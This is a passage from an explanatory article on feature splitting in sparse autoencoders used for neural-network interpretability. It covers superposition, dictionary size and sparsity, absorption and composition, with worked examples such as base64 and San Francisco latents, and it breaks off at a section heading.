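# Feature splitting and why monosemanticity depends on the chosen granularity

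## Neurons, features and learned dictionaries

Researchers try to interpret a neural network's internal activity by breaking it into learned parts, each of which seems to stand for one thing. When they repeat this with a larger number of parts, one part is often replaced by several that stand for narrower variants of the same thing, which is called feature splitting. This matters to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its inner workings, because much of the field's work depends on finding units with a single meaning. If the number of meanings grows with the number of parts, it is not obvious what counts as a single meaning.

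A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, called the layer's activations. In many layers, each number is the output of a neuron, a unit that adds up weighted signals from the previous layer and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron is active, or "fires", when its output is above zero.

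Some neurons fire for one recognisable property of the input. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, cite the curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image classifier, and add that such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. Other neurons fire for several unrelated properties. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, describe one in a very small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. It fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to ask for a web page) and Korean text. InceptionV1 also has a neuron that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

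Neurons like these are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. A monosemantic neuron responds to only one thing. Both terms are usually used informally. *MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes polysemantic neurons as activating on "entirely unrelated concepts", so whether a neuron is polysemantic depends largely on what counts as unrelated. Korean text and HTTP requests are clearly unrelated, but Korean text and Japanese text are harder to classify.

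### Features and superposition

A neuron responds to features, which are properties of the input that the network represents. Features are hard to define more precisely, and Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions. If any function of the input counts as a feature, then "cat plus car" is as good a feature as "cat", which seems wrong. If only properties that humans understand count, the definition excludes any that a network has discovered but people have not. They settle on defining a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admit that this is slightly circular.

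They also suppose that a network represents a feature as a direction. A layer with 512 neurons produces 512 numbers, which define a point in 512-dimensional space, and the presence of a feature moves that point along the feature's direction. If that direction runs along one neuron's axis, that neuron alone carries the feature. But the direction may not follow any neuron's axis, and when there are more features than neurons, they cannot each have their own.

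A network can store more features than a layer has dimensions by representing them as arrows that are not all perpendicular, which is called superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, gives an example with three features in a layer that holds only two numbers. The features are arrows of length one in a plane, at 120 degrees to each other. When one feature is present with strength t, the activation is the point at distance t along its arrow. Projecting that point onto each arrow gives t for the feature's own arrow and −t/2 for the other two, because the cosine of 120 degrees is −1/2. A ReLU then sets the two negative readings to zero, so the recovery is exact. If two features are present at equal strength, each is read at half its true value. If all three are present at equal strength, they cancel and the activation is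 at the origin, so no method can distinguish this input from one with no features.

The same picture shows how a single unit can respond to more than one feature. With the first arrow along the horizontal axis, the horizontal number rises with the first feature and falls with the other two, while the vertical number rises with the second and falls with the third.

Whether a network benefits from storing more features than it has dimensions depends on how often the features occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the networks kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% they kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. A space of n dimensions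 has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with n.

These demonstrations use toy networks. In large trained networks, superposition remains a hypothesis about why neurons are polysemantic, and rotation is another possible explanation. Shi and colleagues describe two features with perpendicular directions, each aligned with one neuron. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, even though the directions are still perpendicular and no information is lost.

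### The sparse autoencoder

If features lie along directions that match no neuron, researchers need a way to find those directions. A widely used tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies of SAEs in language processing alone. An SAE is a small network, separate from the one being studied. Researchers record the studied network's activations on a large amount of text, then train the SAE to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large learned list, called the dictionary.

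Write x for one activation, a list of d numbers. The first step is the encoder, which turns x into a longer list z of n numbers:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + a)

Here E is a matrix with one row for each entry of z, b is an offset common to all inputs, and a is a list of biases. Each row of E works as a template, and the better x matches it, the larger the corresponding number. With a negative bias, a weak match gives a number below zero, which the ReLU sets to zero. Each entry of the dictionary is called a latent, and it is active on an input when its number in z is above zero.

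The second step is the decoder, which builds an approximation x̂ of the original activation:

x̂ = Dz + b

Each column of the matrix D is the decoder direction of one latent. The output x̂ is b plus the sum of each latent's activation times its decoder direction, so inactive latents add nothing. In the example of the three arrows, an SAE with three latents could use the arrows as both templates and decoder directions. With its offset and biases at zero, it would then reconstruct every input that contains a single feature.

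Training adjusts E, D, a and b to make a loss as small as possible, on average over the recorded activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, a coefficient λ times the sum of the latents' activations. Without this penalty, the SAE could use thousands of latents at once for every input, and there would be little reason to expect any of them to be interpretable. A larger λ leads to fewer active latents but a less accurate copy.

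The penalty is meant only to limit the number of activations, but it applies to their size and so shrinks all of them towards zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, OpenAI, 2024) therefore replaced the ReLU with TopK, which keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the others to zero. This removes the need for a penalty, so the loss is just the reconstruction error. TopK uses the same number of latents on every input, however much there is to represent. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) relaxed this constraint by sharing one budget of active latents across a batch of inputs. The resulting SAEs used very few latents on the beginning-of-text token, where the activations carry little information.

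Bricken and colleagues trained a dictionary of 4,096 latents on the 512 neurons of their small model, and one latent fires on text in Arabic script. Such text made up 0.13% of the tokens (the fragments in which a language model reads text) in their data, but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Removing the latent's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters, so the latent reflects something that the model uses. The neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages. They chose this latent partly because a computer can easily recognise Arabic script, so the example shows that latents of this quality exist, but not how common they are.

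Bricken and colleagues, like many others, call the latents themselves "features". A latent is an entry in a dictionary that researchers trained, while a feature is something that the network represents. Using one word for both is convenient, but it assumes that they match, which needs evidence.

### Two numbers that the researcher chooses

A dictionary depends on two settings, its size and its sparsity. The size, or width, n is the number of latents. L0 measures sparsity as the average number of latents active on one input. The researcher fixes the size before training and sets the sparsity directly through k or indirectly through λ, so neither is a measurement of the network.

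Dictionary sizes vary widely in practice. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on the same 512 neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compares eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Gao and colleagues used up to 16 million latents on GPT-4. The 90 SAEs in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) all have 16,384 latents but were deliberately varied in sparsity, with six target levels.

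A dictionary with a lower loss copies activations more accurately, but it is not necessarily a better dictionary. Gao and colleagues explain that adding latents makes a low error easier to reach whether or not the latents are any good. In the limit, an infinitely large dictionary with one active latent per input could copy everything perfectly by having a separate entry for every possible activation, but it would only list the inputs without explaining them.

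Sparsity is no easier to get right. Lamsiyah and colleagues, who stress that good reconstruction is different from recovering the right features, report a synthetic experiment by Chen and colleagues with 128 known features. A TopK autoencoder recovered 98.4% of them with k set at 20 and 23.4% with k at 50. Language models have no such list of true features to check against. Bricken and colleagues tried to score their dictionaries by the total information in the dictionary and the data, but the score did not correspond to how interpretable the latents seemed, so they used a mixture of other measures and manual inspection instead. Leask and colleagues call the choice of dictionary size subjective.

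### Decomposing afterwards or building in

An SAE decomposes a network's activations post hoc, meaning after the network has been trained. It can therefore be applied to networks already in use, however they were designed. The drawback is that the network computed with the activations x rather than the SAE's latents, and the SAE's reconstruction x̂ only approximates x.

The alternative is to train a network whose own units are interpretable by construction. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) counts a method as this kind if the readable parts lie on the path of the network's own computation, so that changing them directly changes the output. Concept bottleneck models meet this test because they first predict a set of human concepts from the input and then compute the answer from those concepts alone. By the same test, SAEs are post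 hoc because the network runs without them, even though researchers can splice an SAE's reconstruction into a running network and observe the effects.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) give a recent example of the built-in kind in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights, the strengths of the connections between units, to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. To decide whether quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark, one of these models uses a neuron that detects opening quotation marks and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Across 20 such tasks, the set of connections needed was about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models of comparable skill. When the team checked units across the full range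 of training text, not just on the task, some were exactly monosemantic and some were not. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the approach from neurons to weights and finds that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can be explained individually.

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey, notes that models of this sort typically do worse than ordinary ones on large and complex tasks. Gao, Rajaram and their co-authors think their own models are unlikely ever to match the capabilities of frontier models.

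A second difficulty would remain even without the first. Before turning to SAEs, Bricken and colleagues tried to build monosemanticity into the architecture. They trained models in which very few neurons could be active at once, down to a single one, which rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. A small calculation shows why. Suppose that four features, A, B, C and D, are equally common and never occur together, that each calls for a different next word, and that the model has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron fires for A only, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three words, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69, so the polysemantic neuron gives better predictions. From this and their experiments,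 they concluded that changes of architecture cannot make a language model fully monosemantic. The mixed result from the weight-sparse models is compatible with that conclusion.

Norrenbrock and colleagues report a similar result for images. Their classifier uses a binary assignment of at most five features to each class, a design that prevents superposition among those features. When trained on a mixture of bird and car photographs, it still learned features that respond to both.

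A neuron that fires on both birds and cars, or on both citations and Korean, clearly has more than one meaning. In other cases, we have to decide how finely to count meanings before we can say whether a unit has only one. The Arabic-script latent fires on Arabic, Farsi and Urdu, so it has one meaning if we count scripts and at least three if we count languages. The neuron that fires on a mix of foreign languages looks polysemantic by comparison, but it too might have a single meaning, "text that is not in English". Larger dictionaries do not remove this ambiguity, since in Bricken and colleagues' experiments they tended to replace a broad latent with several narrower ones.

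## What feature splitting is and what it is not

Bricken and colleagues introduced the term "feature splitting" after comparing dictionaries of different sizes on the 512 neurons of their one-layer model. They kept the sparsity coefficient λ the same, so the dictionaries differed mainly in size. One of their clearest examples is base64, an encoding that writes arbitrary data, such as an image, as a string of letters, digits and the signs + and /. The dictionary with 512 latents had one latent for base64, the dictionary with 4,096 had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

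### Three latents for base64

The single latent in the smallest dictionary seems to fire on every token of a base64 string. The three latents in the middle dictionary together cover the same tokens. One fires mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. These two predict largely the same next tokens, but the digit latent gives much less weight to digits.

The exception comes from the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens before the model reads it. The tokenizer joins two adjacent digits, so "89" becomes one token instead of "8" followed by "9". A single-digit token is therefore evidence that the next token is not a digit, even in a random string. Letters and digits play the same role in base64, but the model can predict better by treating them differently.

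The third latent had no obvious rule. The first clue was its strong response to the token "ICAgICAg", which stands for six spaces. Base64 turns every three bytes of data into four characters, and three spaces become "ICAg". The team decoded the strings that activated each of the three latents most strongly, and only the third latent's strings contained readable text in ASCII, the standard code for plain English characters. This latent seems to respond to base64 that encodes text rather than images or other data. The team had not been looking for this distinction and were surprised that such a small model made it.

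### "The" in mathematical prose

Another latent in the smallest dictionary fires mostly on the word "the" in mathematical writing and makes general mathematical nouns more likely, such as "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem". The dictionary with 16,384 latents has narrower versions of it. One fires on "the" in texts on machine learning and makes "dataset" and "classifier" more likely. Another, for abstract algebra and topology, raises the probability of "quotient" and "subgroup", and a third, for gravitation and field theory, raises the probability of "gauge", "Lagrangian" and "spacetime". The narrower latents differ in how they affect the model's predictions as well as in when they fire. This is some evidence that the model uses the finer divisions, because the SAE isn't trained on those predictions.

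Latents can merge as well as split as the dictionary grows, so this refinement is not a simple tree in which each narrow latent branches off from one broad latent. Bricken and colleagues saw this when they traced the smallest dictionary's three latents for tokens in technical writing through the larger dictionaries.

To trace latents in this way, they needed a rule for linking a latent in one dictionary to a latent in another. They used masked cosine similarity, which compares when two latents fire and how strongly. Write u and v for the activations of the two latents over a large set of tokens. Their cosine similarity is

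cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

which is 1 if the activations are proportional and 0 if the latents never fire together. Bricken and colleagues computed this once on only the tokens where the first latent fires and once on only those where the second fires, then took the larger value. They linked two latents if the result was above about 0.4.

The restriction matters when one latent is much broader than the other. Suppose a broad latent fires on 10,000 tokens and a narrow one fires on 100 of the same tokens, always at equal strength. Their cosine similarity over all tokens is only 0.1, even though the narrow latent never fires without the broad one. On the narrow latent's tokens alone it is 1, so the masked measure links the two latents.

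The 0.4 threshold is fairly lenient. If the broad latent fires on only a share q of the narrow latent's tokens, again at equal strength, the masked similarity is √q, so an overlap of 16% is enough to reach 0.4. Bricken and colleagues chose this value to keep the diagram readable while still showing many of the links, so a link alone does not prove that one latent refines another. They also had to find some refinements by inspection instead of with the similarity measure. For example, small dictionaries had a latent for the token "P" at the beginning of a word, and larger ones had many latents for "P" in different contexts.

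O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used a different rule. They trained SAEs on embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise a text) of about 425,000 astronomy and computer science abstracts. For each latent in a larger dictionary, they found the latent in a smaller one with the most similar decoder direction, which compares what the latents add to the reconstruction, not when they fire. Every latent has a nearest neighbour, so the rule assigns a parent even to a latent with no real counterpart in the smaller dictionary. The dictionaries they mainly studied also differed in sparsity, from 16 active latents out of 3,072 to 64 out of 9,216, which makes it harder to attribute a change to size alone.

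### San Francisco in a larger model

Splitting also occurs in models much larger than the one-layer model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. They found that a "San Francisco" latent in the smallest dictionary corresponds to two latents in the mid-sized one and eleven in the largest.

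The dictionaries grew less than these sizes suggest, because some latents are "dead", meaning they did not fire once on a sample of 10 million tokens. According to Templeton and colleagues, about 2% of the latents in the smallest dictionary were dead, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest dictionary thus had 32 times as many latents as the smallest but only about 12 times as many live ones. The number of San Francisco latents rose at roughly the same rate as that of live latents, but one example is not enough to tell whether this is typical.

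### A definition

Researchers describe splitting in slightly different ways. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, give the example of a "math" latent that splits into narrower latents such as "algebra" and "geometry". In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the new latents must be close to the old one in decoder direction and stand for related but more specific concepts. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, add that the broad latent disappears. In their example, latents for question marks, periods and commas replace a general punctuation latent. The punctuation direction remains only as a component that the narrower latents' decoder directions share.

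These descriptions can be made exact. Take a smaller and a larger dictionary trained on the same layer of the same network, and write A(f) for the set of inputs on which a latent f is active. A latent f in the smaller dictionary splits if the larger one contains two or more latents g₁, …, gₘ that meet three conditions:

- Nearly all of each set A(gᵢ) lies inside A(f).
- Together, the sets A(gᵢ) cover nearly all of A(f).
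- No single latent in the larger dictionary covers nearly all of A(f).

The researcher has to choose a number for "nearly all", as Bricken and colleagues had to choose a threshold for their links. The sets may overlap, and a narrow latent may lie inside two broad ones, which is one reason a refinement need not be a tree.

The third condition excludes what O'Neill and colleagues call feature families. In a feature family, a broad latent and several narrower ones coexist in the same dictionary, so the broad latent has not been replaced.

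The definition refers only to when latents fire, so the latents produced by a split need not make sense. Shi and colleagues describe a study of GPT-2 Small by Makelov and colleagues, in which a binary property concerning position in a sentence was spread across at least ten latents. These latents fired on small, mostly separate sets of prompts, and the sets had no recognisable meaning. This fragmentation can count as splitting under the definition above, but it would not if the new latents had to represent more specific concepts. Shi and colleagues found no study that tests whether the ten or more latents have different roles in the model.

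Splitting also varies with a dictionary's sparsity, not just its size. Chanin and colleagues looked for splitting in published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, and found more of it in sparser dictionaries. They did not need a smaller dictionary for comparison because they started from a known concept, the first letter of a word. They trained a simple classifier to detect the letter from the single best latent, then from the best two, and so on. They counted a split whenever an additional latent raised the F1 score, which combines the classifier's precision with the share of cases it finds, by more than 0.03. For the letter L, a second latent clearly improved the classifier. One latent fired on words beginning with a lowercase l and the other on words beginning with a capital. For the letter N, a second latent made little difference.

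Several other changes can look like splitting when a dictionary grows, and it is easy to confuse them.

### Wholly new latents

A larger dictionary may contain latents for things that had no latent in a smaller one. *Scaling Monosemanticity* found a group of earthquake latents near the San Francisco latents in the two larger dictionaries. The smallest dictionary had no similar latents in that region, and its nearest ones seemed unrelated to earthquakes.

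You can tell whether a latent in a larger dictionary is new or the result of a split by checking which latents of the smaller dictionary are active on the inputs where it fires. It is probably a refinement if one of them covers these inputs as part of a broader, related concept, and it is new if none does. Leask and colleagues developed a way to count both kinds by moving latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one.

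Without a parent, the smaller dictionary may still represent the concept through several latents together. For example, a latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state would be enough to specify New York City.

The same study found that chemical elements that appear often in the training data almost always had their own latent, while rare elements did not. The team repeated the test for cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, with about 12 million live latents, that is slightly less than one occurrence per 12 million tokens. The model could list all of London's boroughs, but the team found latents for only about 60% of them in that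 dictionary.

This result includes both new latents and splits, so it is not a count of new latents. The team passed each concept to the model, took the five most active latents and had a person judge whether an automatically written description of any of them singled out the concept. A latent for a rare metal passes this test whether it is new or has split off from a latent for metals. To tell which, one would have to look at how the smaller dictionary handled the same text.

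### Absorption

In feature absorption, a general latent remains in the dictionary but stops firing on some of the inputs it should cover, because a more specific latent fires there instead. Chanin and colleagues found a latent in one of the Gemma dictionaries that seems to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It does not fire on "short", but a latent for that specific word does. The model can still spell "short", and a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations, correctly detects its first letter.

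They then tested whether the "short" latent carries the missing information. Its decoder direction has only a small component along the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main latent's, but the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Removing its contribution made the model much worse at naming the first letter of "short", and no other latent had nearly as large an effect. Removing the latent no longer had a significant effect once they had taken the "starts with S" component out of its direction.

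Bussmann and colleagues give a similar example from a model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one latent fires on female words and names, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". The corresponding latent in a dictionary of 1,000 no longer fires on "Lily", which has its own latent.

The linking rules described earlier cannot distinguish absorption from splitting, because in both cases the narrow latent in the larger dictionary fires on a subset of the inputs covered by the broad latent in the smaller one. Absorption differs in that the larger dictionary still has a general latent, but with gaps in it. To find such gaps, Chanin and colleagues looked for words that the probe classified correctly but on which none of the letter's own latents fired, then checked whether a single other latent was responsible for the model's answer. The absorption rate is the number of these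 cases divided by the number of words the probe classifies correctly.

Shi and colleagues report mean rates of up to about 0.35, but note that the measure depends on hand-set thresholds and has no estimate of false positives. Chanin and colleagues think the measure is more likely to underestimate the rate, because it misses cases where several latents are jointly responsible or the general latent fires weakly.

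Whether a case counts as absorption or splitting also depends on how we describe the general latent. The base64 latent that fires on letters does not fire on digits, where another latent fires. This is a gap, like the one in the latent for S, if we label the latent "base64", but not if we label it "letters in base64". The label "starts with S, except for 'short'" would also remove the gap in the S latent, but it only lists an exception, whereas the distinction between letters and digits is a rule that applies to new strings. The Arabic-script latent in the same dictionary as the base64 latent is somewhere in between. Bricken and colleagues found five places where it failed to fire on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and another Arabic-script latent was active in each of them. Chanin and colleagues call absorption a form of splitting, while Bussmann and colleagues list it as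 a separate problem.

### Composition

A dictionary can also become more specific by combining features that could vary separately. Bussmann and colleagues call this composition, and give the example of a latent for "red triangle" instead of separate latents for "red" and "triangle". Ten colours and ten shapes would require 20 latents if each had its own, but 100 if each combination did.

A composed latent can be recognised by its two parents, each of which also occurs without the other. A "red triangle" latent, for example, has the parents "red" and "triangle", whereas a "crimson" latent is only a narrower version of "red". When a dictionary contains many combinations like "red triangle", they form a grid in which each colour appears with each shape.

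By this test, the mathematics example is as much a composition as a split. A latent for "the" in machine-learning text combines a word with a subject, and each also occurs without the other. Bricken and colleagues noticed that small dictionaries often have latents for a word in any context or for a context with any word, while larger ones have latents for particular words in particular contexts. One of their larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the". They suggest that such latents could be understood as a family with two dimensions, word and context. These dimensions form a grid, which also helps explain why the refinement is not a tree, since each cell belongs to both a row and a column.

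The model may not represent the word "the" and the subject of the text separately. "The" is followed by different nouns in a machine-learning paper than in a cookery book, so representing the combination could help the model predict the next word. It is easier to establish whether red and triangle are independent in the world than in a network.

Another check examines the latent's decoder direction. If a latent is a composition, its direction may be close to a sum of other directions that recur across the dictionary. Chanin and colleagues mention an experiment in which researchers trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. The second SAE broke an "Einstein" latent into parts for "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Shi and colleagues observe that this method shows how decoder directions can be decomposed but does not test how the latents fire or the effects of intervening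 on them.

### The separation of unrelated meanings

SAEs were meant to separate the unrelated meanings of polysemantic neurons. Like feature splitting, this replaces one unit with several more specific ones. A neuron with four unrelated meanings, including citations and Korean text, might correspond to four latents, one for each. This is not feature splitting, because the four latents are not variants of a single concept that the neuron represents.

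A latent in a small dictionary can also be a mixture of features. When a dictionary has fewer latents than there are features, merging features that tend to occur together can reduce its reconstruction error. Shi and colleagues call this hedging. If a larger dictionary has separate latents for the merged features, the sets of inputs that activate the old and new latents can satisfy all three conditions in the definition of splitting, even if the features are barely related.

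To tell a split feature from a mixture of unrelated ones, one has to look at what the pieces have in common. The letter and digit latents for base64 both fit a short description that excludes most other text, and they predict many of the same tokens. More generally, Bricken and colleagues found that latents with related meanings tend to have similar decoder directions. The pieces of an unrelated mixture need not share any of these properties, and the only accurate description of the whole may be a list of its pieces. One also has to check weak activations, because many polysemantic neurons appear to have a single meaning when one looks only at the inputs that activate them most strongly.

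These tests are not always conclusive. The neuron whose activity best matches the base64 letter latent also fires on program code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses. Bricken and colleagues say it does many things besides representing base64. But all of these are text written for computers. If that counts as one concept, replacing the neuron with a latent for each kind of text is much like dividing base64 into letters and digits.

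## Why a larger dictionary splits features

Training an SAE lowers a loss with two terms, reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty, and neither term measures meaning. Explaining why a larger dictionary has narrower latents therefore requires identifying which term they reduce.

### Blue squares

Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours (red, green and blue) and three shapes (circle, square and triangle). Every input has one colour and one shape. A dictionary of six latents can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so two are active on every input. A dictionary of nine latents can have one for each combination of colour and shape, so only one is active.

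Suppose the six features have perpendicular directions of length one, and each has strength one when present. A blue square then produces the activation blue + square. Separate latents for blue and square each have an activation of 1, so the sparsity penalty is 2λ. The combined latent has the decoder direction (blue + square)/√2, because blue + square has length √2, and it needs an activation of √2 to reconstruct the input. Both dictionaries reconstruct the input perfectly, but the combined latent lowers the penalty from 2λ to about 1.41λ.

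This comparison only makes sense if decoder directions have a fixed length. Otherwise, as Dorrell (2026) points out in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by lengthening the directions and shrinking the activations.

Using latents for combinations reduces the penalty on every input, because every input has a colour and a shape. This is true even if colour and shape are statistically independent, so blue and square don't have to occur together especially often. With m attributes instead of two, the penalty falls from mλ to √m λ, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with m. If a dictionary with only six latents used them for combinations, three of the nine combinations would have no latent, and the added error would outweigh the saving unless λ were large.

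An SAE can learn combinations of features even when the features' strengths vary, as they do in a real network, and even though a latent for equal parts blue and square reconstructs a strong blue and a weak square badly. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested this on a toy network with two pairs of features in two dimensions. The members of each pair pointed in opposite directions, and every input contained one feature from each pair. The SAEs mostly learned combinations when the two strengths were always equal, and did so even more consistently when the strengths varied independently.

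If two features have strengths a and b, separate latents for them have activations that add up to a + b. Two neighbouring combined latents can also rebuild the input exactly, with activations that add up to √2 times the larger of a and b. For strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in the experiment, using the combined latents lowers the average total from 1 to about 0.94.

One commenter on the post objected that the SAEs were not at fault. An SAE learns only from the activations, and if two features always occur together at equal strength, the activations contain no sign that they are two features rather than one. The post's author accepted this for the experiment with equal strengths. The objection is weaker for Leask and colleagues' example, where the activations do contain such a sign. Changing blue to red shifts the activation by the same amount for circles, squares and triangles,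 which would be a remarkable coincidence if the nine combinations were unrelated, but the loss does not take this regularity into account.

The same saving appears in trained dictionaries. Leask and colleagues replaced groups of latents in a GPT-2 dictionary with their closest counterparts from a larger one, and both the number of active latents and the reconstruction error fell on average. Some replacements were close in direction to several of the old latents, as a "blue square" latent would be to "blue" and "square".

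### The limit of a very large dictionary

Dorrell generalises the calculation to any two latents that have different directions and are active on the same input. The two latents' contributions form two sides of a triangle, and their sum forms the third side, which is shorter than the other two combined. A new latent along the third side would therefore give the same reconstruction with a smaller total activation. If the dictionary can hold an unlimited number of latents, the loss is lowest when each input activates only one.

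Inputs can still share a latent if they lie on the same ray from the offset b, meaning they contain the same mixture at different strengths. Adding a latent also isn't worthwhile if no input has a leftover error longer than λ/2, because the extra penalty would outweigh the gain. In one of Dorrell's tests, a dictionary with 30 latents, trained on points arranged in a cross, used only four, one for each arm. A language model's activations are far more varied, so he expects splitting to continue as long as the dictionary grows. A loss that also penalized the length of the dictionary's description would limit splitting.

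This may be how the binary property in GPT-2 Small was spread across ten or more meaningless latents in the study that Shi and colleagues describe. The property occurs alongside many other features, and each mixture lies on a different ray.

### Pets, dogs and cats

Colour and shape are separate attributes, but many reported splits involve a broad concept and its subtypes. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, use the example of pets, dogs and cats. They assume that the network has a basic feature for each, and consider what happens when a dictionary has one, two or three latents for them.

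Suppose texts about dogs have the activation pet + dog, texts about cats have pet + cat, and the two are equally common. With one latent, the best direction is 2·pet + dog + cat, scaled to length one. This latent fires on every text about pets and leaves a squared error of 0.5, while a latent for pet alone would leave an error of 1. It is recognisably a "pet" latent, although its direction also has smaller dog and cat components.

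Two latents, one along pet + dog and one along pet + cat, reconstruct every text exactly, with only one active at a time. Neither fires on all pets, so there is no longer a "pet" latent, and its direction remains only as a component of the other two. A dictionary of two latents could keep a general one if a latent along pet + cat fired on every text and a second along dog − cat corrected the texts about dogs. The reconstruction would still be exact, but each text about a dog would need two active latents and a total activation of 2.83 instead of 1.41.

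With three latents, the dictionary can have one for each feature. In the example so far, the third latent would not reduce the error, because two latents already reconstruct every activation exactly. The "pet" latent returns only if the features vary in strength. For example, if a text has the activation pet + 2·dog and the nearest latent points along pet + dog, that latent leaves a squared error of 0.5, whereas separate latents for pet and dog leave none. Both must be active at once, so whether the "pet" latent returns also depends on how many active latents the researcher allows.

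Peng and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a dictionary is large enough, the number of active latents is right and the strengths vary freely, then it has latents that fire on the same inputs as the parent and each child, at least for families that are common enough in the data. The decoder directions are less certain. Because every dog is a pet, there are many ways to divide an activation between the two latents. For any number ε,

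s·pet + t·dog = (s − εt)·pet + t·(dog + ε·pet)

where s and t are the strengths of pet and dog. A positive ε moves part of the pet feature into the "dog" latent. The "pet" latent's activation, s − εt, cannot be negative. If the dog feature is sometimes much stronger than the pet feature, as the theorem assumes, this rules out a positive ε, and the "pet" latent fires on every dog.

They looked for this pattern in practice by training TopK SAEs on gemini-embedding-2, an embedding model from Google. The table gives their results for words beginning with "a". Each figure is recall, the percentage of words with a given beginning on which the latent fires.

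| Dictionary size | Latent | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | general "a" | 100 | 96.2 | 87.7 | 99.3 |
| 2,048 | general "a" | 100 | 23.6 | 33.9 | 38.8 |
| 2,048 | "ab" | 0 | 87.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2,048 | "ap" | 0 | 0.3 | 88.7 | 0 |
| 2,048 | "as" | 2.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 78.3 |
| 131,072 | general "a" | 100 | 95.0 | 93.2 | 98.0 |
| 131,072 | "ah" | 87.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 131,072 | "ab" | 0 | 74.9 | 0 | 0 |
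| 131,072 | "ap" | 0 | 0.3 | 79.8 | 0 |
| 131,072 | "as" | 2.9 | 0 | 0 | 76.5 |

In the middle dictionary, the general latent still fires on all words in "ah", which have no latent of their own there, but it misses most words in "ab", "ap" and "as". Peng and colleagues call this splitting. Under the definitions in the previous section, it is closer to absorption, because a general latent remains but misses some of the words it should fire on. In the largest dictionary, the general latent misses few words, even though all four narrow latents are present.

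The two smaller dictionaries also had fewer active latents on each input, 32 compared with 128 in the largest. When Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest, the dip in the general latent's performance disappeared. They suggest that splitting may mainly result from too tight a limit on active latents. If so, a larger dictionary would not by itself remove the general latent.

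A related sign of mixing is that the narrow latents point in similar directions. Latents along pet + dog and pet + cat have a cosine similarity of 1/2, whereas separate latents for dog and cat have 0. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses such similarity to measure composition, by averaging each latent's highest cosine similarity with any other. For 22 latents that detect an initial "a", Peng and colleagues found a median pairwise similarity of 0.144 in a dictionary of about 32,000 latents and 0.008 in the largest. They think the cluster of San Francisco latents in Claude 3 Sonnet is also a set of such mixtures, and that Anthropic's sparsity penalty was too high. They haven't tested this on Claude. All their experiments, including separate tests of whether latents persist as dictionaries grow, used embedding models, and activations inside a language model may behave differently.

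### Absorption and first letters

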